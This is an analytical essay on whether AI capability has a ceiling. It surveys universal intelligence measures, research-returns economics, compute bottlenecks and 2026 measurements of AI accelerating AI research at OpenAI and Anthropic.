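The score can never exceed 1. If coin tosses determine each bit of a program, the probability of producing a particular program of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*). Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so each series of tosses can produce at most one program. The probabilities, and therefore the weights, add up to at most 1. Each reward is also at most 1, so the weighted total is too.

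AI systems can keep improving on this measure forever even though their scores are bounded. Suppose that each generation gets the maximum reward in one more environment than the last and does equally well in all the others. Scores then rise with every generation, but the total gain stays below 1, as in the sequence 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It considers every environment in the list, favours those that are simple and fit what it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. One could try every shorter program to see whether any gives the same description, but some would run forever, and the halting problem means there is no general way to identify them. The score Υ is uncomputable for the same reason, so *An Approximation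 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) investigates how to turn it into a practical test.

The measure also depends on which programming language defines *K*. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, to justify the weights. Any other weights with a finite total would still give the measure an upper bound, whichever language is used. This bound comes from how Legg and Hutter built the scale, and does not by itself show that ability in the ordinary sense has a limit.

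### Is intelligence bounded?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrates a limit on intelligence with a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. A player there could learn a perfect strategy, and nobody could behave more intelligently than that, so no increase in computer speed could cause an intelligence explosion.

Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. This would take far too much computing, so programs can approach perfect play but not reach it in practice. Hutter thinks the same may be true of intelligence in general, with AIXI as the optimum that real systems approach. Rescaling a bounded score can make it infinite at the optimum, but he doubts that this would correspond to a real intelligence explosion.

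Hutter leaves open the possibility of an explosion. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which survives or gains power. He thinks much more intelligent beings are probably possible, but says he cannot rule out that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals. We can therefore infer little about future AI from an upper bound on intelligence unless we also know how close humans are to it.

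Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". AIXI, for example, must learn about its environment from experience and can perform only the actions available to it. In Legg and Hutter's framework, some environments give little reward whatever the agent does.

### How much can a system gain by rewriting itself?

Yampolskiy presents an argument from information theory that self-improving software can gain very little knowledge. The argument rests on a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about the algorithmic complexity of a program, which is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Suppose an isolated program writes a successor, which writes another, and so on. Anyone with the first program can reproduce the *n*th by running the process *n* times. A description of the *n*th program therefore needs only the first program, a short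 instruction to repeat the process, and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. A million rounds of rewriting add only about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30.

The calculation is correct, but algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Someone could in principle reproduce the trained program from the rules, the training code and the random number generator's starting value. Training therefore added almost no algorithmic information, but it turned a program that moved at random into one that played better than any human. A short program that searched every line of play would play even better, but it would take far too long to finish.

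A short program can list every theorem of Peano arithmetic by trying all possible proofs, so finding a particular proof adds little algorithmic information, however valuable the proof is. The new 3SUM algorithm also has a short description, but nobody had found it in decades of searching. Much of what people mean by intelligence is the ability to find such proofs and algorithms in a reasonable time.

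Hutter warns against equating speed with intelligence. If a simulated world and all its inhabitants sped up equally, the inhabitants would not notice a difference. If an agent speeds up but its environment does not, the agent has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking longer about a fixed amount of information.

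The logarithmic bound applies only to an isolated system, and an AI can take in outside information by running experiments or reading new material. One megabyte of data that no program can compress adds about eight million bits, far more than the 20 bits from a million rounds of isolated rewriting. Yampolskiy leaves open whether self-improvement requires contact with the outside world. His argument is strongest against an AI that tries to discover facts about the world by thought alone. It does not rule out that rewriting could make an AI much better at using the information it already has.

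He also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program cannot solve a problem, but then changes its own code and solves it. He argues that the change was part of the program's own activity, so the original program could solve the problem after all. He concludes more generally that an agent that can produce a more intelligent one must already be equally capable. He equates what a system can do now with what it could do after enough preparation. By the same reasoning, anyone able to write a world-class chess program would already be a world-class chess player.

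A better reason to doubt long-lasting self-improvement is that the gains may shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. The first run might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more no gains would remain. These figures are illustrative. A system that could invent new methods might keep improving for longer.

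## Do diminishing returns to research imply a ceiling?

Diminishing returns to research do not imply a ceiling on capability, but they do not rule one out. If the *n*th round of research adds 1/*n* to capability, returns diminish and the total is only about 14.4 after a million rounds, but it eventually passes every finite level. If the *n*th round adds 1/*n*² instead, returns diminish faster and the total never exceeds 1.645.

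In growth equations, returns diminish as capability *A* rises, regardless of how many rounds of improvement it took to get there. If the pace of progress depends only on *A* and is positive at every level, *A* has no ceiling, because it could level off only where the pace fell to zero. This holds even when returns diminish very sharply. With d*A*/d*t* = e^(−*A*), starting from *A* = 0 and with time in years, *A* reaches 10 after about 22,000 years and 20 after about 485 million. *A* still has no upper limit, although growth this slow would be indistinguishable from a ceiling in practice.

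Ord points out that in the standard economic models of research, diminishing returns can slow progress but never halt it. He attributes this to the simple power laws in those models and adds that more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. So the claim that progress has a ceiling needs evidence beyond diminishing returns. Most of the debate is instead about whether returns diminish slowly enough for progress to accelerate.

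### Yudkowsky's version of the question

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement becomes possible when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to (unrelated to the constant *k* in the growth equation). If *k* is 0.9, one neutron leads to ten in total, counting itself, however long the team waits, but if *k* is above 1, the number grows exponentially.

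Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons in it doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because splitting atoms release a few of their neutrons late. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, it would have taken a tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three positions on the returns to AI research:

- **Below 1.** Each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so self-improvement fizzles out.
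- **Slightly above 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its gains, and AI would gradually speed this up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
- **Well above 1.** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could.

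In the first case, an AI that does *w* units of work improves by log *w*. Reinvesting the gain brings the total improvement to log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. If *w* is 1,000, the first three values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so this sequence has a ceiling. But the ceiling depends on counting the original work only once. If the AI did another 1,000 units of work every round, its total work after *n* rounds would be at least 1,000*n*, whose logarithm has no upper bound.

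Yudkowsky called his own evolutionary argument heavily oversimplified. He wanted each side to describe the returns with a curve that historical evidence could refute. Later researchers found a suitable equation in economics.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed this equation for the growth of technology in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. As before, *λ* measures the gain from having more researchers at once, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Ord's formula for the growth exponent *p* follows once AI does the research:

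1. Let *C* be the computing power available for running AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research, so *L* = *CA*.
2. Substituting this into the equation gives d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).
3. If *C* is fixed, *δC*^*λ* is a constant. This is the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.
4. Since *β* is positive, *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

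Economists call *r* the returns to research. If *λ* is 1, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. *r* is fairly easy to estimate because, when *A* and *L* both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *L*. This follows because the growth rate of *A* is *δL*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*), which stays constant only if *λ* times the growth rate of *L* equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*.

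Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of *r* by supposing that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that *λ* is 1. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If *r* is 3, each takes 37% less time. Continuing these patterns gives the following totals:

| Doublings of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 months | 5 months | 2.4 months |
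| 10 | 4½ years | 10 months | 2.7 months |
| 20 | 91 years | 20 months | 2.7 months |
| 30 | about 1,800 years | 30 months | 2.7 months |

Efficiency passes every finite level in all three columns, but only the last column has a singularity. Researchers often say that the loop "fizzles" when *r* is below 1. Unlike Fermi's reactor with *k* below 1, however, the loop never runs out of gains, although they take longer and longer to reach.

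*r* alone does not determine how sharply growth accelerates, because *p* also depends on *β*. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, sets *λ* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.32, so *r* is 1.25 and *p* is 1.08. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, *r* is still 1.25 but *p* is 1.2. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, the singularity comes after 12½ years in the first case and 5 years in the second.

### Bloom's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

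In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists published "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which compared growth in several fields with growth in the research behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how Bloom's group did this for the US economy as a whole. Bloom's group measured output as total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

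From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the number of researchers by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. The group's own central estimate was 0.32, with *λ* set to 1 and *β* at about 3.1. At those values, with a constant number of researchers, each doubling of productivity would take more than eight times as long as the one before.

Erdil and colleagues found that these data are weak evidence because productivity and research both rose so steadily that they are almost perfectly correlated. The 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating *λ* from *β* as three independent observations would. They do not rule out *λ* = 0, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. Anyone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of *r*, but the data do little to support that belief.

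Choosing what to count as research is also difficult. A college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and doubling spending may not double useful research if the additional researchers are less productive. Bloom's group wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out which research to count, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Other critics have argued that reasonable changes to the measure of research alter the group's conclusions, particularly for Moore's law.

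The 18-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites for Moore's law also comes from Bloom's group. It is good evidence that progress became harder, but it does not imply a low *r*. An 18-fold rise is about 4.2 doublings of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled about 21 times if each doubling took two years, or 29 times if it took 18 months. Dividing by 4.2 gives an *r* of about 5 to 7. Eth and Davidson report similar estimates from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. They warn that these may be too high, because manufacturing experience and larger production runs also made computing cheaper.

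So ideas can become much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Chip researchers could not start an explosion by themselves because better chip designs did not produce more chip designers, but AI research could produce more AI researchers.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they converted gains in its rating into savings in computing, with about 99 rating points counting as one doubling of efficiency. For computer vision, they estimated the number of researchers from the number of people who had published papers on both vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson give these central estimates:

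| Type of software | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

The vision estimate is the most relevant to current AI, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so it does not establish that *r* is above 1. The range also leaves out any error from using the number of authors as a measure of research.

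Eth and Davidson argue that the true value of *r* for AI is probably higher, because these estimates cover only training efficiency, and developers also improve models after training and give them new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these two kinds of improvement could as much as double *r*, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. The adjustments are judgments, and the upper half of the range depends on them.

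Training efficiency is also not quite the right measure for the research equation, because the number of AI researchers that a computer can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Eth and Davidson reply that OpenAI found similar rates of improvement in image recognition, where the compute needed for training halved every 16 months and the compute needed for running halved every 15.

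Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the estimates to language models. When they measured research by the number of published papers, the central estimate was higher than for vision or reinforcement learning. They also measured it by OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing is given two thirds of the weight, its estimated share of research costs, *r* is about 0.96.

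Both measures omit research that spreads between fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique that came largely from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would lower the measured growth in total research and raise the estimate of *r*.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, assuming that both software efficiency and research effort triple every year. But the estimates of software progress they list range widely. If research effort still triples every year, software progress of 2.5-fold a year would make *r* about 0.8, while tenfold progress would make it 2.1. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the true value is above or below 1.

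These estimates also do not measure returns to intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would be of little use. More intelligent researchers might be worth far more than additional ones, which would raise *r*. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower *r*.

### How large could a software explosion be?

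Even if *r* starts above 1, it has to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson reason that a fixed set of computers can run only finitely many different programs, so there must be a limit to how capable software can make them. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability. People were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and probably not the most intelligent possible.

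Much depends on the distance to the limit. Suppose, for example, that *λ* is 1, the limit is 30 doublings of efficiency away, and *r* falls linearly to zero as software approaches it. Progress then accelerates until *r* falls to 1 and slows down after that.

| Starting *r* | Doublings before progress slows | Fastest growth rate (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 20 | about 500 |

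If *r* starts at 1.4, efficiency still rises nearly 400-fold before progress slows, but the pace of progress never triples. If the limit were only ten doublings away, efficiency would rise just sevenfold before progress slowed. So a value of *r* above 1 is compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to an enormous one. The starting pace could also be very fast. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after automation, companies will be able to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

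In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the explosion by running a model many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain quantities, including the distance to the limits of software. According to discussion of the paper, they estimated this distance by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. The paper calls the results especially speculative. The reply to one critic accepts that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. Widening the range at both ends would also give more probability to explosions that stop early.

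### Does scarce compute stop the loop?

The research equation has no limit on how much research people or AI systems can do in parallel. If the number of researchers went to infinity, progress under the equation would immediately be infinite. Ho and Whitfill object that nobody could make infinite progress in five minutes, however many brilliant researchers they had, because experiments take time and computing power. Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

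The outcome depends on how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is below 1, each input becomes a bottleneck when the other is plentiful. The table uses a standard formula to show the factor by which total research effort rises, assuming computing stays fixed and initially accounts for two thirds of research costs.

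| *σ* | 1,000 times as many AI researchers | Unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.83 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 6.2 | 58 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 126 | no limit |

With unlimited labour, values of *σ* on either side of 1 have completely different consequences, but with a thousand times as many researchers, values of 0.91 and 1 give fairly similar results. A forecaster interested in the next thousandfold increase therefore does not need to know whether *σ* is exactly 1.

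Ho and Whitfill consider *σ* = 1 as a baseline. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), which is equivalent to dividing *λ* by three. This also divides *r* by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 becomes about 0.3 to 1.3, so only the upper end would still produce an explosion.

But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of *σ*, and *r* returns to its original value. Eth and Davidson make a similar argument, noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient.

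This reply works only if small experiments are informative. If researchers must test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, they will use efficiency gains to train better models at that scale, and the number of experiments will not rise. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) treats the possibility of such an explosion as central to whether AI could improve as quickly as in the AI 2027 scenario. Josephson and a team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. That supports the view that computing is a bottleneck, though past discoveries do not show how well AI researchers could get by with less experimentation if they had to.

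Direct evidence on *σ* is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning different computing budgets to researchers and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

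A bottleneck in experiments doesn't imply a ceiling on software efficiency. If unlimited AI labour raises research effort by at most half, as in the first row of the table, the research equation still allows efficiency to grow forever, but without accelerating.

A shortage of computing for training could impose a real ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements have their full effect only in large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithm quality *A*. If *T* stays at 10, capability rises to 100 when *A* reaches 10, and better algorithms can't raise it further. Some parts of software also have low ceilings. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better use of the chip can at most double the program's speed.

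### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The argument about bottlenecks assumes that the supply of computing is fixed, but capable AI could also earn the money to expand it. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such connected loops in "When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?". Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and identify three kinds of feedback:

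- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI increases economic output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable.
- The additional output also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

A loop's strength is the product of the percentage effects of a 1% change at each step, adjusted for how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones. When all three loops have strengths below 1, progress accelerates if those strengths add up to more than 1. For example, loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 could not sustain acceleration alone, but together they total 1.1. An estimate of *r* below 1 for software therefore does not rule out an explosion that also involves hardware and the wider economy.

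The second loop can contribute even if algorithms stop improving. But it requires people or machines to build chips and power stations, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. Their model also applies to a single company that spends its revenue on computing, and a company can buy existing chips much sooner than the whole economy can build more.

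## What do measurements of AI speeding up AI research show?

Measurements show that AI has made AI research faster. At Anthropic, models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. This is good evidence about the current speed of research and some evidence that progress is accelerating, but very little evidence about whether capability has a ceiling.

### How much research can agents do?

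*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks writing code for inference (running a finished model).

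OpenAI's September report of the same name says that earlier in the year, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate to agents. If researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rates understate progress. The rates also cannot exceed 100%, so 46% can double at most once more, but this limit comes from measuring success as a percentage and does not imply a ceiling on capability.

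The work that agents cannot do still takes time, which limits how much a given success rate speeds up research. Suppose that a researcher spends half the day monitoring training runs and half writing inference code, and that a task takes none of the researcher's time if an agent completes it. With success rates of 79% and 25%, agents do 52% of the work, and the researcher finishes the day's work about 2.1 times as fast. If agents became perfect at monitoring but no better at coding, the speed-up would rise only to about 2.7 times. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

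OpenAI also measured activity. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $600 in August to $2,400 in the November report. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI alone.

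### Output and productivity at Anthropic

Measures of output can greatly overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers contributed eight times as much code a day as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. But working code may still be unusable. Another METR note found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

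Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from the model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says this could mean that AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but considers that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced the model, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later.

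AI has improved much more on some narrow tasks. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is direct evidence that AI can improve part of the process that produces AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

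The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

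METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

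The factor falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI's contribution the pace would have been about 1.2. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

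AI progress has accelerated before for reasons other than AI speeding up research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. It also fitted several kinds of curve, including hyperbolas, to four measures of capability. Two straight lines, the second steeper, fitted three of them best. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A self-reinforcing loop should keep making the slope steeper, but the best fits for those three measures show only one increase.

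A single unusually strong model can also be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that if Mythos Preview's jump came from extra computing power, later models might return to a slower trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and fitted a jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump with no change in pace.

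Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of METR's case. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR says much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

The withheld material includes an analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This part of the assessment is the most relevant to a ceiling, and it is evidence against an imminent one but does not rule out a later one.

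Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

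### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible token. If it gave probability *q* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average.

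| Probability given to the correct token each time | Loss | Perplexity | Bits needed to store each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2.77 | 16 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1.39 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a model as training a compressor because a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits, as the last column shows. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss record and proposed using perplexity in shared safety standards.

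The test text must be new to the model, because a model could reach a very low loss on text it had memorised. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, one of them calls this code the best such test they have.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. According to the fitted lines, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in all the years covered before it.

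Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this record as evidence that pretraining is still improving. The record is also a reason not to infer a ceiling from a plateau, since anyone who did so in late 2025 would have been wrong within months.

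The break does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, comparing the rates before and after the break is misleading, because OpenAI was stalled in the first period and catching up in the second. Over the whole record, loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the rate before the break.

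Part of the pattern may also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this, but Mowshowitz himself doubts it. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the test uses only a small amount of text.

### Why loss has a floor

Loss cannot fall below zero, which a model would reach only by predicting every token with certainty. The lowest achievable loss is higher, because some text is unpredictable. If a programmer is equally likely to choose either of two variable names, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that choice.

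Suppose loss is now 0.5 above its floor, *E*. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach *E* in about 3.2 years, or sooner if the rate kept rising. A quantity with a floor therefore cannot fall forever at a constant or rising rate. It can still fall forever at a shrinking rate, just as 1 − 1/2ⁿ rises forever without reaching 1.

Standard scaling laws describe a slowdown of this kind. They treat loss as a floor plus an amount that shrinks as a power of the computing used. If this amount is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.15, for example, halving it takes about 100 times as much computing. Each further halving takes another 100-fold increase and lowers loss by half as much as the previous one. Cotra and colleagues point out that under these laws loss should fall more slowly over time, which makes the acceleration in 2026 more striking.

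The floor on loss does not limit capability. Large gains in ability could continue even when loss is very close to its floor, because loss averages over easy and hard predictions. Suppose that one token in 10,000 gives the answer to a difficult problem, and that a new model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 99%. Average loss falls by only (ln 99)/10,000, or about 0.0005, although the model now almost always predicts an answer it used to miss almost every time.

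As with questions per error, the choice of scale can create a singularity. If loss fell in a straight line to *E*, 1/(loss − *E*) would become infinite on the date loss reached *E*, but the model would only have become as good as possible at predicting that kind of text.

Loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

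A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls has not produced an equal change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither ECI nor another capability index, MCI, shows the same break. As a hypothesis to explain the gap, METR suggested in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

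### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but doubts that the feedback loop can sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If the threshold is a strength of 1, as in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, its current strength is 0.1 to 0.2. At a strength of 0.2, each gain leads to another 0.2 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times the original gain.

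Naam argues that impressive AI scores hide sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. He wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November assessment is evidence that progress has accelerated, though a doubling of the pace is far from a runaway process.

One objection to the argument about resources is that it depends on the choice of axes. On a scale such as ECI, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success at a given kind of task, much as rating points do in chess. A graph of ECI points against spending can therefore show severe diminishing returns even though the same data show steady returns when odds or effective compute replace ECI points. Exponentially growing resources also do not imply a weak loop, because software efficiency may grow even faster, and the estimates of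 *r* do not settle whether it does.

But METR's figure does not refute Naam's estimate either, because METR measured the pace of progress while Anthropic's computing power and staff could also grow. The strength of the loop depends on how much faster research would go if AI improved and those inputs stayed the same. A company with a weak loop could still double its pace by combining useful AI tools with much more computing power. Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

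Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, takes no position on whether an intelligence explosion will happen and questions how much the answer matters in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, even without one.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, identifies three assumptions behind an intelligence explosion:

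1. The loop is closed, so models can keep producing better models.
2. Each generation brings larger improvements than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

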